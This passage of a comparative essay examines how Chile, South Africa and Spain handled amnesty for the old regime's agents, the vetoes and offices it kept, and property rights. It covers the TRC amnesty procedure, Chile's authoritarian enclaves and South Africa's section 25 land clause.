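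The court added that the families could still sue for damages. The families replied that Chilean law required them to prove the crime and name the culprit first, which they could not do without the investigation the court had forbidden. In March 1991 they took their complaint to the Inter-American Commission.

Manuel Guzmán Vial, a professor of criminal law, argued in *Decreto Ley No 2.191, de 1978 sobre Amnistía* (Guzmán, 1991) that the decree was hardly a law at all, because the people who issued it were pardoning themselves, and that it violated the Geneva Conventions. In his view, even a valid amnesty would not stop judges from investigating. The Corte Suprema de Chile defended amnesties in general as a lesser evil, in which a country overlooks some crimes to avoid a graver breakdown of peace. That argument is harder to apply to this decree than to an amnesty granted to end a conflict,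 because the decree's issuers declared in its preamble that the conflict was over.

The Concertación promised in its 1989 programme to seek the end of the decree, but it left the decree in force, and accounts of how hard it tried differ. The government told the Inter-American Commission that it had attempted a repeal, but that amnesty bills had to begin in the Senate, where the unelected members deprived it of a majority. Jorge Correa Sutil, the former secretary of Chile's truth commission, later testified for the state that the government itself never proposed a bill. Some of its members of Congress did, mainly as a gesture, since they too lacked the votes.

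Correa Sutil also listed the arguments for leaving the decree alone. Much of Chile's legal system, including rules that the new government depended on, came from the junta, and declaring one of its decrees void would cast doubt on the rest. The Catholic Church had praised the amnesty in 1978 as an end to political repression, and many people had already benefited from the amnesty. Another of the state's experts pointed out that repeal might change little, because the constitution entitles an accused person to the most favourable criminal law.

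Aylwin could create a truth commission without the Senate's approval, and did so within weeks of taking office. Raúl Rettig, a former senator, chaired its eight members, some of whom had supported the military government. They had nine months and could not compel anyone to testify. They did not publish the names of perpetrators, and they covered deaths and disappearances but not torture that victims had survived. Their report of February 1991 recognised 2,279 victims. A successor body took on 634 unsolved cases along with new ones and brought the total to 3,197. Aylwin presented the report on television and asked the families' forgiveness on behalf of the state. He also urged the Supreme Court to let judges investigate before they applied the amnesty. The army rejected the report's account of what it had done.

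A 1992 law gave victims' families pensions, health care and student grants, and exempted their children from military service. Elvira Gómez received one of the pensions. Five days after the coup, when she was more than eight months pregnant, she had seen police shoot her husband, Luis Almonacid, in the street outside their home. She lost the baby from the shock. Over the years the state paid the family about $98,000, plus some $12,000 in student grants, and the commission's report includes her husband's name. She still wanted a trial, and in November 1992 she asked a court to reopen the case.

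Chile thus learned a good deal about its dead from relatives, the Church's files and a taxpayer-funded commission. The officers whom the decree protected did not have to contribute anything. The decree bound the families and Aylwin's government because the Supreme Court enforced it and the Senate would not repeal it.

### South Africa: amnesty on application

The National Party wanted an amnesty that required no disclosure, and the ANC refused. Late in the talks, the negotiators settled the matter in an unnumbered passage, often called the postamble, at the end of the interim constitution. The preamble to the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995) repeats its main phrases. According to both texts, South Africa needed understanding but not vengeance, reparation but not retaliation, and *ubuntu*, roughly the idea that people are human through one another, but not victimisation.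 To that end, amnesty "shall be granted" for acts associated with political objectives in the conflicts of the past.

This made the amnesty compulsory but left the dates and the procedure to the next parliament, in which the ANC had a large majority. The old government therefore had a firm promise of amnesty but very little control over the conditions. Parliament assigned the amnesty decisions to a committee of the new Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), whose chairman was Archbishop Desmond Tutu.

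Suppose that a security policeman had abducted and killed an ANC activist in 1986. Under the Act, the full text of which SAFLII, a legal database, publishes, his case would go through these stages:

1. He applied in writing within twelve months, a period that the authorities later extended. The act had to fall between 1 March 1960 and 6 December 1993. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, an amendment to the interim constitution later moved the second date to 10 May 1994, the day of Mandela's inauguration. That let in the far-right bombers who had tried to stop the election.
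2. The amnesty committee, under a judge, investigated. It could refuse a plainly non-political crime on paper, and could also grant amnesty on paper for lesser offences. A killing counted as a gross violation of human rights and required a hearing, normally in public. The committee had to notify the dead man's family, who could attend, testify and produce evidence.
3. He had to show a political objective. A policeman qualified if he had acted in good faith against a liberation movement and within his authority, or reasonably believed that he had. A guerrilla qualified if he had acted for a known organisation. Nobody qualified who had acted for personal gain or out of malice towards the victim.
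4. The committee weighed the motive, the context, the target, any orders and the gravity of the act, and asked whether the act was in proportion to its objective. A bomb in an empty police station and a bomb in a full restaurant may serve the same cause, but the second is much harder to call proportionate.
5. He had to disclose all the relevant facts. A lie on a material point meant refusal, as the Truth and Reconciliation Commission explained. The Act did not require him to apologise.

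If he met these conditions, the committee had to grant the amnesty, and it published his name and the act in the government gazette. Any trial then ended and any prison sentence lapsed. The family could no longer sue him, and under section 20(7) they could not sue the police or the state either. Any civil judgment they had already won remained in force, and his accomplices remained liable unless they applied too. The committee passed the family's name to another committee, which recommended reparations. If the amnesty committee refused his application, prosecutors could go ahead with a case against him.

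The committee enforced the political tests. In 1999 it refused amnesty to the two men who had murdered Chris Hani, partly because their party had never ordered or approved the killing. That year it also refused amnesty to the policemen who had sought it for the death of Steve Biko, the Black Consciousness leader who died in custody in 1977. It did not believe their story that he had been hurt in a scuffle.

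The Truth and Reconciliation Commission registered 7,127 amnesty applications. The United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission* lists 7,112, of which 849 (12 percent) were granted, 5,392 were refused and the others were withdrawn. The number of grants depends on the date of the count, because the amnesty committee held hearings until May 2001. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* records 568 grants by December 1999, and some later tallies come to almost 1,200.

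The low approval rate makes the process look stricter than it was for its intended applicants. Many applicants were ordinary criminals hoping for early release, and the committee turned them down without a hearing. Security policemen who confessed did far better. The Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation* reports that thirty members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch applied for amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders and 22 abductions. The committee granted amnesty in 120 instances and refused it in nine, a rate of 93 percent.

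These men came forward because they feared prosecution. A perpetrator had a reason to confess only if the risk of conviction seemed worse to him than public exposure. In 1996 the courts convicted Eugene de Kock, the commander of a police death squad, but acquitted the former defence minister, Magnus Malan, in a trial over a massacre, so the risk was hard to judge. Few generals or politicians of the old government applied for amnesty.

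### The families' challenge in AZAPO

The families of some of the best-known victims wanted trials instead. The Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO), a Black Consciousness party, challenged section 20(7) in court alongside Biko's widow, Ntsiki, and relatives of Griffiths Mxenge, a murdered lawyer, and of Fabian and Florence Ribeiro, a couple whom gunmen had killed at their home. They argued that the interim constitution gave everyone the right to have a court settle their disputes, and that parliament could not take that right away from people whose relatives the state had killed. They also argued that international law obliged South Africa to prosecute such crimes.

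The Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld the section on 25 July 1996 in *Azanian Peoples Organization (AZAPO) and Others v President of the Republic*. Judge Ismail Mahomed wrote for the majority, and Judge John Didcott reached the same result in a separate judgment. Mahomed accepted that the section took away the families' right to go to court, but found that the constitution authorised this, because its postamble required amnesty and the word "amnesty" was wide enough to include civil claims. He also held that international law's duty to prosecute applied chiefly to wars between states, and that the rules for civil wars encouraged broad amnesties once the fighting ended.

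He also defended the bargain on its merits. Most of these crimes had happened in secret, and the families had little hope of proving them unless the perpetrators talked. A man who would lose his house in a civil suit had almost as much reason to keep quiet as one who would go to prison. This part of the argument has good support, since the United States Institute of Peace notes that officials destroyed records on a huge scale between 1990 and 1994. Mahomed added that without the promise of amnesty the negotiators might never have reached a settlement. That is plausible, but the court could not test it, and the ruling did not depend on it.

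Exempting the state from liability was harder to explain, since the fear of prison that might keep a person from confessing doesn't apply to a government department. Mahomed answered that the country had limited money and many victims, so Parliament could reasonably choose to spend the money on reparations and reconstruction for many people rather than on damages for the few who could still prove a claim. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later relied on this judgment when it argued that the state had a duty to pay reparations.

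The families who had brought the case got different outcomes. Dirk Coetzee and two other former policemen received amnesty for Mxenge's murder in August 1997, after a court had convicted them but before it sentenced them. The committee refused amnesty to the policemen who applied for it over Biko's death. About 21,000 people gave the commission statements as victims, some 2,000 of them at public hearings, and many learned for the first time how a relative had died.

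South Africa got more in return for granting immunity than Spain or Chile did, because each perpetrator had to supply facts that the victim's family could challenge in public. But perpetrators received amnesty as soon as the committee approved it, while victims had to wait for parliament to decide how much to pay them. The commission had recommended annual grants for six years, but in 2003 the government announced a single payment of 30,000 rand, then about 4,000 dollars, to each victim on the commission's list.

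## Political power kept by the old regime

An amnesty keeps the old regime's agents out of court, but it gives them no say in what the next government does. They need offices, votes or colleagues inside the state to have that influence. Chile's junta wrote vetoes into the constitution, and its opponents could not remove them without the agreement of the political right. South Africa's National Party got cabinet seats until a fixed date. Spain's officials got very few written guarantees, but nearly all of them kept their jobs.

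### What Chile's junta built

Political scientists call the powers that Chile's junta reserved for its side "authoritarian enclaves". One was a set of appointed seats in the Senate. The 1980 constitution provided for nine appointed senators and two elected ones from each of 13 regions, so the appointed senators would have made up just over a quarter of the house. The National Security Council chose four former commanders. The Supreme Court chose two of its own former judges and a former comptroller general, the official who checks whether government acts are legal. The president chose a former minister and a former university rector.

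The National Security Council consisted of the president, the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the four serving commanders, who outnumbered the other members four to three. The council could "represent" (*representar*) its view to any state authority on matters it thought gravely endangered the institutional order or national security. Montes and Vial explain that the comptroller general uses the same verb when refusing to give a decree legal effect, so critics feared that the officers could claim a veto over the government.

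The president also needed the council's consent to dismiss a commander. When a post fell vacant, he had to choose from the five most senior officers, and the officer he chose served for four years. The constitution exempted the commanders already in office, including Pinochet, from that limit and let them stay for up to eight years after the handover.

The rules for amending the constitution also protected the old regime's power. Most amendments required three-fifths of both houses, and amendments to some chapters required two-thirds. On the most sensitive subjects, the next elected Congress also had to approve the amendment.

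### The bargain of 1989

After Pinochet lost the plebiscite of October 1988, his own side had reasons to reopen the 1980 constitution. Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, points to two mistakes in the drafting. Once Congress had passed an amendment, the president could send back new wording, which Congress could accept by a simple majority. Right-wing senators might therefore vote for a modest reform that Aylwin could then turn into a sweeping one. The drafters had also forgotten to include the chapter on amendments among those that could be changed only with a second Congress's approval, so the Concertación could rewrite that chapter first and use its new rules to change the rest.

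The regime would also now have to hand an opponent the eight-year presidential term it had written for Pinochet. Any amendment before March 1990 needed a plebiscite, and the government had little hope of winning one if the opposition campaigned against it. The opposition expected to find the constitution much harder to change after taking office.

In April 1989 the Concertación and National Renewal, the more moderate of the two right-wing parties, jointly proposed to abolish the appointed Senate seats, except those for former presidents, and to elect Congress by proportional representation. The government refused to change the composition of the Senate. Pinochet rejected terms that his interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, had accepted. Cáceres resigned, but the other commanders insisted on an agreement and Pinochet had to reinstate him.

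The final package lifted the ban on Marxist parties and abolished the second-Congress requirement. It raised the number of elected senators to 38, which cut the appointed share to 19 percent. It also added the comptroller general to the National Security Council, giving civilians and officers four votes each, and replaced "represent" with "make known". A dismissal now needed five votes, so even if all four civilians voted to remove Pinochet, one of the other commanders would have had to join them.

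In return, the opposition closed the loophole that would have let Aylwin rewrite amendments. It accepted the appointed senators, a two-thirds rule for more chapters, and a first presidential term of only four years. It also agreed to let the junta alone write the law on the armed forces, and to make it an "organic constitutional law", which Congress could change only with the votes of four-sevenths of all members of each house. Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989* adds that the regime gained, perhaps most importantly, voters' approval of its constitution in a free vote, which it had not had in 1980.

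Some on the left of the Concertación had wanted to keep the loophole and use it after the election. Aylwin's side objected that Allende's government had governed through legal loopholes before the coup, and that a fight over the rules could give the hard right the crisis it wanted. Montes and Vial think the opposition's leaders were too cautious. Pinochet probably lacked the support at home and abroad to stop the transition, though nobody could be sure of that at the time. They also suggest that the Concertación had a less noble reason to accept a Senate it did not control. It wanted to keep inflation low and investors calm, and it could blame the Senate when unions and the poor asked for more than it meant to deliver.

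The junta spent its last months passing what Chileans called *leyes de amarre*, or tying-up laws. One barred the new Congress from investigating the old regime's acts. Another gave tenure to almost all public employees, so Aylwin could fill only about 400 posts, compared with some 30,000 under his predecessor. Generous retirement terms for Supreme Court judges let Pinochet appoint nine replacements, a majority of the court. The armed forces law guaranteed the military at least its 1989 budget in real terms, plus a tenth of the state copper company's sales. It also let the president promote or retire officers only if their commander proposed it.

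### Two seats in every district

The electoral law gave every district two seats, and each list could put up two candidates. A list took both seats only if it won more than twice as many votes as the next list. Otherwise the top two lists took one each.

Suppose one list wins 60 percent of the vote, another 35 and a third 5. The first list would need 70 percent, twice the second list's share, to take both seats, so the two larger lists get one each despite the 25-point gap. The second list would win a seat however the other 65 percent was divided. Any list with more than a third of the vote was therefore certain of half the seats. This threshold suited the right well, since the regime had just won 43 percent in the plebiscite.

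In the December 1989 Senate election in western Santiago, the Concertación's list won 58.9 percent of the vote and the right's won 30.9 percent. The Concertación needed 61.8 percent, twice the right's share, to take both seats, so only its leading candidate was elected. Its other candidate, the socialist Ricardo Lagos, won around 400,000 votes but lost the second seat to Jaime Guzmán, the leading intellect behind the 1980 constitution, who won about 224,000.

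Valenzuela calculates that if the two most popular candidates in each district had won, the right would have elected nine senators instead of 16, and the Concertación would have had 86 deputies, a two-thirds majority in the lower house. Under proportional representation, the Concertación would have had about 60 of the 120 lower-house seats, since it won about half the votes, but with its allies it held 72. So the system denied the largest coalition a two-thirds majority but still gave it more than its proportional share. It disadvantaged parties outside the two big coalitions, above all the Communists, on either comparison.

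The table shows how many votes each kind of law needed if every member took part.

| Kind of law | Share needed | Deputies, of 120 | Senators, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Majority | 61 | 24 |
| Organic constitutional law | 4/7 | 69 | 27 |
| Most constitutional amendments | 3/5 | 72 | 29 |
| Amendments to protected chapters | 2/3 | 80 | 32 |
| **Seats held by the Concertación and its allies, 1990** | | **72** | **22** |

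Aylwin's side had enough votes in the lower house to pass anything except the constitutional amendments that required the largest majorities. It had won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but the nine appointed members gave the right a majority of 25 to 22, so Aylwin's side could not pass even an ordinary law there without votes from the right.

### How the vetoes ended

The enclaves restrained Aylwin less than Pinochet had intended. Congress debated and trimmed the military budget. Aylwin could not retire officers on his own initiative, but he could force out an officer who had served the maximum time in his rank by refusing to sign his promotion. He convened the National Security Council several times, mostly to discuss subjects such as drug trafficking, and it never took on the supervisory role its designers had imagined.

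At least four attempts to remove the enclaves failed under Aylwin and his successor, Eduardo Frei, because the right withheld its votes, especially the Independent Democratic Union, the party closest to the old regime. In July 2000, however, senators from both right-wing parties proposed abolishing the appointed seats.

Montes and Vial explain the change by who would fill those seats. The president appointed two senators directly, and over time the Concertación also influenced the choice of judges, commanders and comptrollers who could fill the others. Former presidents who had served six years received seats for life, so Frei had one and Lagos, who had become president in 2000, would soon have another. Pinochet had given up command of the army in 1998, and the right was now losing votes because of its closeness to the military. Parties that had defended the appointed senators as their protection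 began to expect that these seats would give the other side a majority. The right had made the same calculation in 1991, when it agreed to local elections that stopped Aylwin's side from appointing more than 300 mayors.

Congress completed the reform in August 2005. The reform abolished the appointed and lifetime seats from March 2006, reduced the National Security Council to an advisory body, and let the president dismiss commanders. Lagos, who had lost to Guzmán in 1989, signed the revised constitution. In *Reflexiones en torno a la transición chilena*, Santos Pérez (2015) distinguishes a "limited" democracy, in which inherited rules restrict what a government can do, from a "protected" one, in which the armed forces also intervene. In those terms, the reform ended the protected democracy but left some of the inherited limits. Santos Pérez adds that politicians had become used to settling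 matters among themselves, which no amendment could change.

The two-seat system lasted longer because politicians on both sides had reasons to keep it. The Independent Democratic Union openly benefited from it. The Concertación always called for proportional representation, but its members of Congress had won their seats under the existing rules and could lose them under new ones. Congress replaced the system in 2015, when a centre-left government won the few extra votes it needed. In the 2017 election, the first under proportional rules, a new left-wing alliance called the Broad Front won 20 of 155 seats in the lower house.

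By then many Chileans wanted to replace the constitution. A rise in metro fares in October 2019 set off enormous protests, and within a month most parties had agreed to hold a referendum on whether to write a new one.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2020 | Should Chile write a new constitution? | 78 percent yes |
| 4 September 2022 | The elected convention's draft | 62 percent against |
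| 17 December 2023 | The elected council's draft | 56 percent against |

The convention of 2021–22 had 155 members and needed two-thirds to approve each article. The right won only 37 seats, too few to block anything. The draft declared Chile a plurinational state, replaced the Senate with a chamber of regions, and set out a long list of social rights. In the council elected in 2023, the right held about two-thirds of the seats, and the draft gave constitutional protection to private health insurance and pension savings. In both cases the side that lost the election had no veto over the draft, and voters rejected it.

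These results support the case for requiring both camps to agree on a constitution, but not for letting generals choose senators. They also do not show that Chileans had come to like Pinochet's constitution, because rejecting the draft in either vote left the existing text in force, and voters had no way to reject both texts. Congress has meanwhile continued to reduce the old obstacles to reform. It lowered the majority required for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths in August 2022 and for organic laws to an absolute majority in January 2023.

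### South Africa: power with an expiry date

According to press coverage in Southern Africa Report (1992), de Klerk was still demanding guarantees in October 1992 that would have kept his party in government indefinitely. The idea that broke the deadlock came from Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing. In *Negotiations*, an article for the journal *African Communist*, Slovo (1992) proposed a "sunset clause" under which the constitution would require power-sharing only for a fixed number of years.

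Slovo's starting point was that the ANC had forced the government to negotiate but had not defeated it militarily. He saw no guarantee that the ANC would be stronger in two years, when the economy might be in ruins. He also distinguished holding office from holding power, telling the Independent (Carlin 1992, *ANC radical softens his line*) that even a 70 percent majority would leave the ANC with the same civil service, judges, army and police the day after the election as the day before. He thought most of these people cared less about politics than about their jobs and pensions, and that if the ANC guaranteed those, the far right would find fewer recruits among them.

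Slovo judged any concession by whether it would permanently block the way to non-racial democracy. He accepted power-sharing for three to five years, provided that the smaller parties could not paralyse the cabinet, but rejected a permanent veto. He said his motives were purely selfish and that he was not trying to be kind to white people.

His critics thought he had misjudged what the concession would do to the ANC. Pallo Jordan, a member of its executive, argued that the movement was giving up confrontation to seek common ground with its enemy. Dixon (1992), in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, quotes his warning that by keeping the old police and army, the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". Jordan could accept a coalition if the ANC chose one, but he thought a constitution that imposed one would deny self-determination from the start. Cronin, in *The Boat, the Tap and the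 Leipzig Way*, a paper on the ANC's strategy from the same period, had a related worry. Both sides wanted to leave apartheid behind, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Cronin warned that if the ANC overlooked this disagreement, it would end up with the old privileges in a new constitutional form.

The ANC's executive argued for two days. We The People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* credits Albie Sachs, a lawyer on the executive, with bringing the two camps together. He argued that a coalition would keep de Klerk's party inside a government whose programme the ANC would set, where it could do less damage than outside. The ANC accepted power-sharing, guaranteed civil servants' jobs for at least five years, and agreed to consider an amnesty.

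South Africa's interim constitution allocated ministries in proportion to parties' seats in parliament. Three parties qualified for the cabinet in 1994, with 377 seats between them. Dividing 377 by 28, one more than the number of ministries, set a quota of about 13.5 seats per ministry. The ANC's 252 seats entitled it to 18 ministries, the National Party's 82 to six, and Inkatha's 43 to three.

These ministers had more modest powers. The South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993) required the president to seek consensus on which party ran each ministry, but his decision prevailed if there was none. Party leaders chose who filled the posts. Ministers had to follow cabinet policy, and the president could dismiss those who refused. The National Party could therefore argue its case and run some departments, but it had no veto.

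The National Party left South Africa's coalition government after two years, giving up its seven seats in the 30-member cabinet, including de Klerk's, on 30 June 1996. Inkatha stayed in the coalition. The Independent's *National Party steps out of SA coalition* reported that the main reason for the departure was the lack of any power-sharing after 1999, and that the party's right wing was angry that the party had failed to secure state-funded schools that taught only in Afrikaans. In The Irish Times' *De Klerk's move poses question for Chief Buthelezi*, de Klerk calls it "unnatural" to stay in a coalition whose principles everyone knew were on their way out. Mandela regretted the departure but described it as a coming of age.

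The National Party's early exit shows a weakness of fixed dates for the beneficiary. A party that will lose its seats in three years has little influence to trade now, and it must prepare for an election in which it will have to answer for decisions it could not stop. Despite this preparation, the National Party's share of the vote fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, and its successor dissolved itself in 2005.

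For the ANC, the clause worked much as Slovo had promised. No part of the army or civil service tried to overthrow the new government, and the disaster Jordan had warned of did not happen. How much the guarantees contributed is less clear, since many officials might have stayed loyal to whoever paid them. The guarantees also cost money and took up time. The government had to merge the old administration with those of the homelands while keeping people it did not need. When it offered severance packages in 1996, many experienced officials it wanted to keep took them.

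### Spain: continuity with almost no clauses

Suárez could dismantle Franco's system legally because Franco's Fundamental Laws could be amended with the approval of the Cortes and of voters in a referendum. One of them, from 1958, seemed to prevent this because it declared the principles of the National Movement "permanent and unalterable", and Juan Carlos had sworn to uphold them. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the king's former tutor and the president of the Cortes in 1976, described the legal route as going "from the law to the law". He reasoned that the 1958 law was a Fundamental Law like the others, so the same procedure could change it.

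Drafters of transitional constitutions still use eternity clauses. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* discusses them as guarantees of a political settlement and compares them with sunset clauses. Franco's eternity clause lasted 18 years and failed once the people in charge of enforcing it no longer wanted to.

The legal route mattered most to officials and officers. A colonel who had sworn to obey Franco's laws could obey Suárez's without breaking his oath, and a judge could go straight from applying the old statutes to applying the new ones. The procedure also gave Franco's deputies some influence over what replaced them. Conservatives among them wanted majority voting, and Suárez compromised by offering proportional representation with a minimum number of seats for every province, which favoured thinly populated and mostly conservative provinces.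 In 1977 his party won 47 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote, while the Communists won 6 percent of the seats with 9 percent of the vote. Every province still has at least two deputies.

The monarchy also survived, without the separate referendum that the opposition had wanted. Suárez told the journalist Victoria Prego in 1995 that he had written the king into the Political Reform Act because the government's polls predicted that the monarchy would lose such a vote. Spanish television first broadcast the remark in 2016. The Communists accepted the crown in 1977, in the weeks after Suárez legalised them. The Socialists proposed a republic during the constitutional debates, lost the vote and accepted the result. In the 1978 referendum, Spaniards could either approve a democratic constitution with a king or reject the whole text.

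Spain's 1978 constitution took away the king's power to govern, but it protects the crown with the kind of rule that Chile's negotiators removed in 1989. To abolish the monarchy, two-thirds of each house must agree, parliament must dissolve, two-thirds of each new house must agree again, and voters must then confirm the decision. The crown is the exception in Spain because the constitution strongly protects this part of the old order.

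No government in Spain's transition tried to remove Franco's judges, police or military officers as a group. In January 1977 Prime Minister Suárez abolished the Public Order Court, which had tried Franco's political opponents, but several of its judges later rose to the Supreme Court or the new National Court. The government renamed and reorganised the police but kept their personnel. In June 1977 the interior ministry gave a medal to Antonio González Pacheco, an inspector whom many former prisoners accused of torture.

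Keeping Spain's army intact carried the greatest risk. In November 1978 the authorities discovered a plot to seize the cabinet. A military court sentenced Antonio Tejero, one of the plot's leaders, to seven months in prison. He stayed in the Civil Guard, and in February 1981 he led the assault on parliament.

The failure of that coup made reform easier. A military court sentenced General Alfonso Armada, one of the chief plotters, to six years, and in 1983 the civilian Supreme Court raised this to thirty. The Socialists, who took power in 1982, placed the chiefs of staff firmly under the defence minister, cut the number of officers, and lowered the judges' retirement age to 65. They needed only ordinary parliamentary majorities for these changes, because no clause guaranteed the old officials anything beyond their normal rights as state employees.

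### Expiry, consent and retirement

| Power kept | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's command of the army | A fixed date | 8 years, to 1998 |
| Chile's appointed senators | An amendment that the right supported | 16 years, to 2006 |
| Chile's two-seat elections | A law needing votes from outside the government | Seven elections, 1989–2013 |
| National Party's cabinet seats | A fixed date in 1999, but the party left early | 2 years, to 1996 |
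| Spain's judges, police and officers | Retirement and ordinary laws | Up to a full career |

A sunset clause lets the opposition concede a great deal of power because it knows when it will get that power back. Nobody has to renegotiate the bargain, and the old rulers have time to get used to losing power. But the clause only postpones the commitment problem, since the protection expires just when the old rulers have become weaker. De Klerk's party could accept an end date partly because it also got protections without one, including a bill of rights, a constitutional court and the article on property.

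A veto is more reassuring to those it protects if it cannot be removed without their consent, and this is the best argument for Chile's vetoes. Country Studies concludes that the right would have been much more willing to conspire with the army if it had lost its guarantees in 1990, and that the restrictions helped Aylwin hold a broad coalition to a moderate programme. Chile became a stable democracy before the authoritarian enclaves were gone, which some scholars had predicted was impossible. But the elected majority could not reform the system until its opponents' interests changed. The appointed senators kept blocking reform long after anyone seriously feared a coup, until they were no longer useful to the right.

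Spain kept the old regime's officers, judges and officials in place without a written agreement. This avoided a purge, which might have provoked the officers and would have left courts and ministries short of trained people. It also left later parliaments free to act. But an unwritten concession has no deadline and no clause for critics to repeal. It fades slowly, as people retire. A judge appointed at 30 in 1975, the year Franco died, could still have been hearing cases in 2010.

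Some of these powers lasted longer than others partly because their holders were stronger. Chile's army in 1989 could refuse an end date for the appointed senators, while South Africa's National Party in 1993 was too weak to insist on a permanent share of the cabinet. Pinochet's own post as army commander is a fairer test of how much the drafting mattered, because the same junta wrote it into the same constitution as the appointed seats. He was the old regime's most powerful remaining figure, yet he gave up command of the army on schedule in March 1998. The next day he took a lifetime seat in the Senate.

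## Property and wealth left in place

Political seats and military commands expire or pass to someone else when their holders retire, but property goes to heirs and buyers. Someone who still owns a farm or company after a change of regime keeps it until a later government taxes it or takes it away. In Spain and Chile, the opponents of the old regime mostly left existing ownership in place. South Africa's negotiators argued over property until the last days of the talks, and the country's constitution now protects owners and obliges the state to change who owns the land.

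### South Africa's starting point

The Natives Land Act of 1913 restricted land ownership by race and left black South Africans, then 67 percent of the population, with 7 percent of the arable land (Lennon 2019, *The Politics of Land Rights in the Transition to Democratic South Africa*). A 1936 law provided for expanding the land reserved for them to about 13 percent of the country, and these reserves later became the homelands. Albie Sachs, the ANC lawyer who later became a Constitutional Court judge, said in a lecture that 15 percent of the population came to own 87 percent of the land (Tambo Foundation, *Does the Constitution Stand in the Way of Radical Land Reform?*). The 87 percent covers everything outside the homelands, including cities, state forests and national parks. White-owned farms took up roughly 80 million hectares, about two-thirds of the country.

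In 1993 the average black South African had about a ninth of the income of the average white one. Hall (2024), in *The Constitution's Mandate for Transformation*, points out that much of the wealth produced by cheap land and labour had moved out of farming and into houses, shares, foreign assets and children's education. Land was the most visible of people's losses, and one of the few that a government could physically give back.

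### The interim property clause

In July 1991 the ANC's national conference adopted guidelines that rejected any constitutional protection of property. Within months its negotiators had dropped nationalisation and accepted that the state would pay for what it expropriated. They considered taxing landowners to fund the payments but soon gave that up too. By February 1993, Hall writes, the ANC had agreed to "just compensation" that courts could review, so the public would pay most of the cost of land reform.

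The National Party wanted unconditional protection for all private property. The smaller Democratic Party, which was close to business, agreed with the ANC that the state should be able to expropriate property for land reform as well as for roads and dams. Mining houses and other large companies pressed for a property clause at least as hard as farmers did, and had more influence. In June 1993, 500 representatives of rural communities marched on the talks to demand that the negotiators remove the clause and guarantee the return of land to people the state had evicted. The parties kept the clause and agreed on its wording on 26 October, which settled the last major issue holding up the interim constitution.

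The property clause in South Africa's 1993 interim constitution gave everyone the right to acquire, hold and dispose of property, and allowed expropriation only for public purposes. A separate part of the constitution provided for land restitution. Hall reads the limit to public purposes to mean that wider land reform required owners' cooperation.

This first clause applied only under the interim constitution. The 34 principles that the negotiators set for the final constitution did not mention land or private enterprise, which Sachs counts as one of the ANC's main successes. The principles therefore left the elected assembly, in which the ANC held more than 60 percent of the seats, free to write the different clause that it adopted.

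### What section 25 says

The parties settled the final property clause at midnight on 18 April 1996. The preamble to South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* reproduces the clause in full.

| Subsection | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | The state may deprive people of property only under a law that applies generally, and never arbitrarily |
| 2 | It may expropriate for a public purpose or in the public interest, subject to compensation that those affected agree to or a court decides or approves |
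| 3 | The compensation must be "just and equitable" |
| 4 | The public interest includes land reform, and property is not limited to land |
| 5 | The state must take reasonable measures, within its resources, to help citizens gain access to land on an equitable basis |
| 6 and 9 | People whose hold on land is insecure because of past racist laws have a right to secure tenure or comparable redress, and Parliament must pass a law to provide it |
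| 7 | People and communities who lost property after 19 June 1913 because of such laws have a right to its return or to equitable redress |
| 8 | Nothing in the section may stop the state from carrying out land reform to redress racial discrimination, but any departure from the section must pass the constitution's general test for limiting rights |

The clause no longer includes a positive right to hold property. Organised farmers and business groups complained about this to the Constitutional Court in 1996 and argued that compensation should equal the market price. The court answered that other democracies protect property in many ways, and that some don't protect it in their constitutions.

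Subsection 3 lists five factors for setting compensation: the current use of the property, the history of its acquisition and use, its market value, the state's past investment and subsidies, and the purpose of the expropriation. It doesn't rank them. Suppose a farm would sell for 10 million rand, and the owner's family built it up with cheap state loans and a state-funded dam now worth 4 million. A court could decide that 6 million is just, because the public has already paid for the rest. If the subsidies were worth 10 million, the same reasoning could reduce the compensation to zero.

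The date in subsection 7 is that of the Natives Land Act. Sachs recalls that the ANC debated the choice of date at length in a series of workshops. The state had forcibly removed some three and a half million people after 1913, and their identities and former homes were well known. Records of earlier conquests were much poorer. Groups had moved, merged and fought one another over the same ground for centuries, so a claim might depend on which moment a court chose. Workshop participants also feared that claims based on precolonial kingdoms would strengthen chiefs who had worked with apartheid and would leave out farm workers and city dwellers. They decided that the descendants of people dispossessed before 1913 should benefit through general land reform, without claims to particular farms.

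Section 25 assesses the claim of a family that lost a farm by what the family had before the eviction, and the claim of the present owner by what the owner has today. The state has to pay the owner, so taxpayers bear most of the cost of reconciling the two claims.

Subsection 8 matters to people who think the clause favours reform. Under it, a law that departed from the compensation rule, for example, would have to be reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society, and a court would decide whether it was. Hall therefore goes further than the text in calling the subsection a trump card that frees land reform from the other subsections.

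### The 30 percent target

In its 1994 election programme, the ANC promised to redistribute 30 percent of agricultural land, about 25 million hectares, within five years. The government later moved the deadline to 2014 and then to 2030. It chose to buy land from owners who wanted to sell, a policy known as "willing buyer, willing seller". Sachs and his colleagues had worked hard to keep that principle out of the constitution.

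By about 2018 the state had transferred some 8 to 9 million hectares through redistribution and restitution, roughly a tenth of commercial farmland. The agricultural economists Johann Kirsten and Wandile Sihlobo put the share closer to a quarter by adding farms that black buyers bought privately, land that the state bought and kept, and land whose claimants took money instead. Both figures fall short of the target for 1999. The lower one measures what the programme delivered to people, while the higher one measures how much land has left white ownership or been subject to a settled claim.

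A government audit in 2017 found that white people owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals, and black Africans 4 percent. These figures leave out land belonging to companies, trusts and the state, and the communal land of the former homelands, where millions of black South Africans live, mostly without title deeds. Lennon and many others mistakenly cite the 4 percent as the black share of all land.

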